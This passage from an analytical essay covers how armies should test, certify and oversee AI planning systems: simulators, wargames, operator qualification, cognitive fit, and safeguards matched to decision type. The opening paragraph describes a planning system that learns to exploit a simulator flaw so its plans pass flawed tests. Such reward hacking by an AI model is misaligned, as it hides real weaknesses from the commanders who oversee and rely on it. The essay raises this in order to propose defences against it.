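Simulators are also open to reward hacking. Druce compares the problem to an old video game in which stabbing repeatedly in one corner made the player very hard to beat. A planning system might learn to exploit the fact that simulated enemy units never look behind them. If the army tests the resulting plan in the simulator the system was trained in, the plan will pass. A second simulator built by a different team, or a wargame in which officers play the enemy, is more likely to expose the problem.

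A system that compares many plans also tends to overrate the winner. Suppose that 300 plans are equally good and that chance typically moves each one's simulated result up or down by three hours. The top plan will look eight or nine hours better than the average. Running new simulations of that plan will remove most of this false advantage.

Wargames with human players allow for an enemy who adapts, but a staff can play only a few. A plan that wins half the time has a one in eight chance of winning three games in a row, so three straight wins don't show that a plan is strong. The players may also share the staff's idea of how the enemy thinks. Real operations aren't a clean test either. Pfaff (2026) points out in *From Reliability to Fit* that a failed plan may still have been the best one available and that a successful plan may rest on a spurious correlation.

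The commander mainly gives up time. Reviewers can also reject an original plan because it looks wrong, as Sherman would have rejected Grant's march on Vicksburg. A staff can reduce that risk by requiring every objector to name the assumption they doubt and then testing it.

### Exercises, qualification and certification

All the designs so far depend on people who know when to use a system and when to stop using it. Premise 4 is as much about those people as about the software, and most of the recommendations by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, are about them.

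CSET wants commanders to specify beforehand when, where and in what circumstances their staff may use a system. For the river crossing, a commander might allow crossing forecasts in normal conditions but not during floods, because none of the 200 invented exercises took place in a flood. Operators involved in lethal operations would take exams to qualify for their role. Units would recertify regularly and share performance data with the specialists who test the system. Each unit would have a responsible AI officer, who would record flaws and user errors and report incidents to a higher authority, much as armed forces already do with accidents.

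Operators need to learn things about accuracy that a specification sheet may not show. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, describe an inspection system that classifies 95 per cent of image sections correctly. If an object takes up 30 sections and errors are independent, the system makes at least one mistake on 78.5 per cent of objects. An officer who had heard only the first figure would trust the system far too much. Stadelmann and colleagues also propose special laboratories where a team and its AI system train together, so that each system suits a particular team.

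Certification requires many practice cases. To be 95 per cent confident that a unit and its system make serious mistakes in fewer than one case in 20, the army would need to see 59 representative cases in a row without a serious mistake, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5 per cent. If the contractor replaces the model, the count has to start again. An army that takes certification seriously will therefore often use an older model, and its soldiers will spend days on certification exercises instead of other training.

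Organisers should plant mistakes in exercises, as in the StarCraft study, and tell participants afterwards which ones they missed. This matters more as systems improve. Pfaff cites an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat worry that officers who lean on AI will never develop judgment of their own. They want academies to train officers to challenge recommendations and units to keep a way of working without the software.

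### Pfaff's cognitive fit

Anthony Pfaff, a researcher at the US Army War College, thinks armies should judge planning systems by "cognitive fit" instead of reliability. Cognitive fit is how well the people, software, data and procedures together suit the environment where decisions are made. Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer, and mysteries, which don't, and would use cognitive fit for mysteries. Identifying a tank is a puzzle, while the enemy's intentions and the best response to them are mysteries.

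Fit has three parts. Representational fit is whether the system detects relevant information and presents it accurately and clearly without overloading people. Inferential fit is whether people and software together produce plausible explanations that suit the situation and help them act. Adaptive fit is whether those explanations lead to timely decisions and whether the staff revise them when results come in. The staff would assess all three in each round of decisions and watch for drift.

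Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, gives the example of enemy armour in a valley. Software reports that the vehicles are too spread out for defence and too irregular for an attack. The staff think of two explanations, a feint or the protection of something valuable nearby, such as air defences. They have the software search for radio signals and supply vehicles that would support one explanation or the other, and they update their view as evidence arrives. Nobody has to follow the software's calculations, because the staff treat its output as a clue to investigate.

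This partly answers premise 2, since what matters is that the staff understand the enemy rather than the model. It also bears on premise 4, because it measures whether advice improves what the staff do next. But fit is harder to measure than reliability. A staff can have a clear picture, a plausible explanation and a quick routine for updating it, and still be wrong about the enemy. Pfaff himself warns that relying on experience can reinforce people's biases.

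Exercises could measure how quickly a staff abandons a false assumption. Organisers could tell the staff that the brigade needs the bridge, then time how long they take to drop that belief once scouts report preparations for fording further south. The War College team that stuck with an unworkable AI plan and nearly lost its game would have done badly on such a test, however accurate the model was. Because the organisers know the truth, they can also check whether a staff that changes its plans quickly also changes them correctly.

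### Matching the design to the decision

No single design suits every decision. *Combining AI control systems and human decision support via robustness and criticality* (Woods, Grushin and colleagues, 2024) proposes relying on an AI control system in safe situations and calling on a person in others. For a commander, the right design depends mainly on how much time there is, whether the decision is reversible, and whether the outcome will show whether the advice was good.

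Choosing a supply route is the easiest case. The staff usually have hours to decide, a convoy can often turn back, and everyone soon knows when it arrived and what it lost. With 40 convoys a week, an army would collect 1,600 cases in 40 weeks, enough to detect the three-point gain in the hypothetical comparison of forecasting models. The army can start with an interpretable model and use the results to decide whether to replace it. But an ambush is irreversible, and the old results will be misleading if the enemy learns the preferred route.

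Operators have minutes or less to decide on a strike against a moving target, and they cannot undo it. Writing for the Modern War Institute, management professor Michael Santoro argues that a last-minute human override is the weakest safeguard in such cases. He gives the example of a white van that may be carrying explosives or a family. A tired operator who has no more information than the system is unlikely to judge better, so Santoro wants armed forces to decide beforehand how much risk of missing a threat or harming civilians they will accept. Operators would then watch for signs that the system as a whole is going wrong.

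The argument holds when the operator knows no more than the system, but sometimes the operator knows more, for instance after seeing children get into the van. The legal duty to verify targets where feasible also remains. Limits set in advance, a certified crew and agreement between separate sensors are therefore minimum conditions, and the operator must still be able to stop the strike. If the sensors disagree and there is no time to find out why, the safer default is not to fire, unless waiting would put other lives at immediate risk. Some real targets will escape as a result.

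Staff have weeks to work on a campaign plan, which is enough time for explanations, several simulators and wargames against human opponents. But they see only one outcome, which is little evidence of whether another plan would have done better. They should use disagreement between systems to find plans worth studying, without requiring the systems to agree before a plan can go forward. They can also arrange the campaign so that its early steps test the most doubtful assumption while the commander can still change course.

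| Decision | Time available | Reversibility | Can outcomes be checked? | Most suitable designs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supply route | Hours or days | Usually high until an attack | Yes, soon and many times | Interpretable model by default, with an opaque one after a measured gain; staff review of the route |
| Strike on a moving target | Seconds or minutes | None | Partly; the hit is often visible, but who was there may not be | Limits set in advance; qualified operators and certified units; agreement between separate sensors; power to stop the strike |
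| Campaign plan | Weeks or months | High at first, then falling | Only once, and ambiguously | Staff review, simulations and wargames; explanations fitted to the user; exercises that test cognitive fit; disagreement as a prompt for study |
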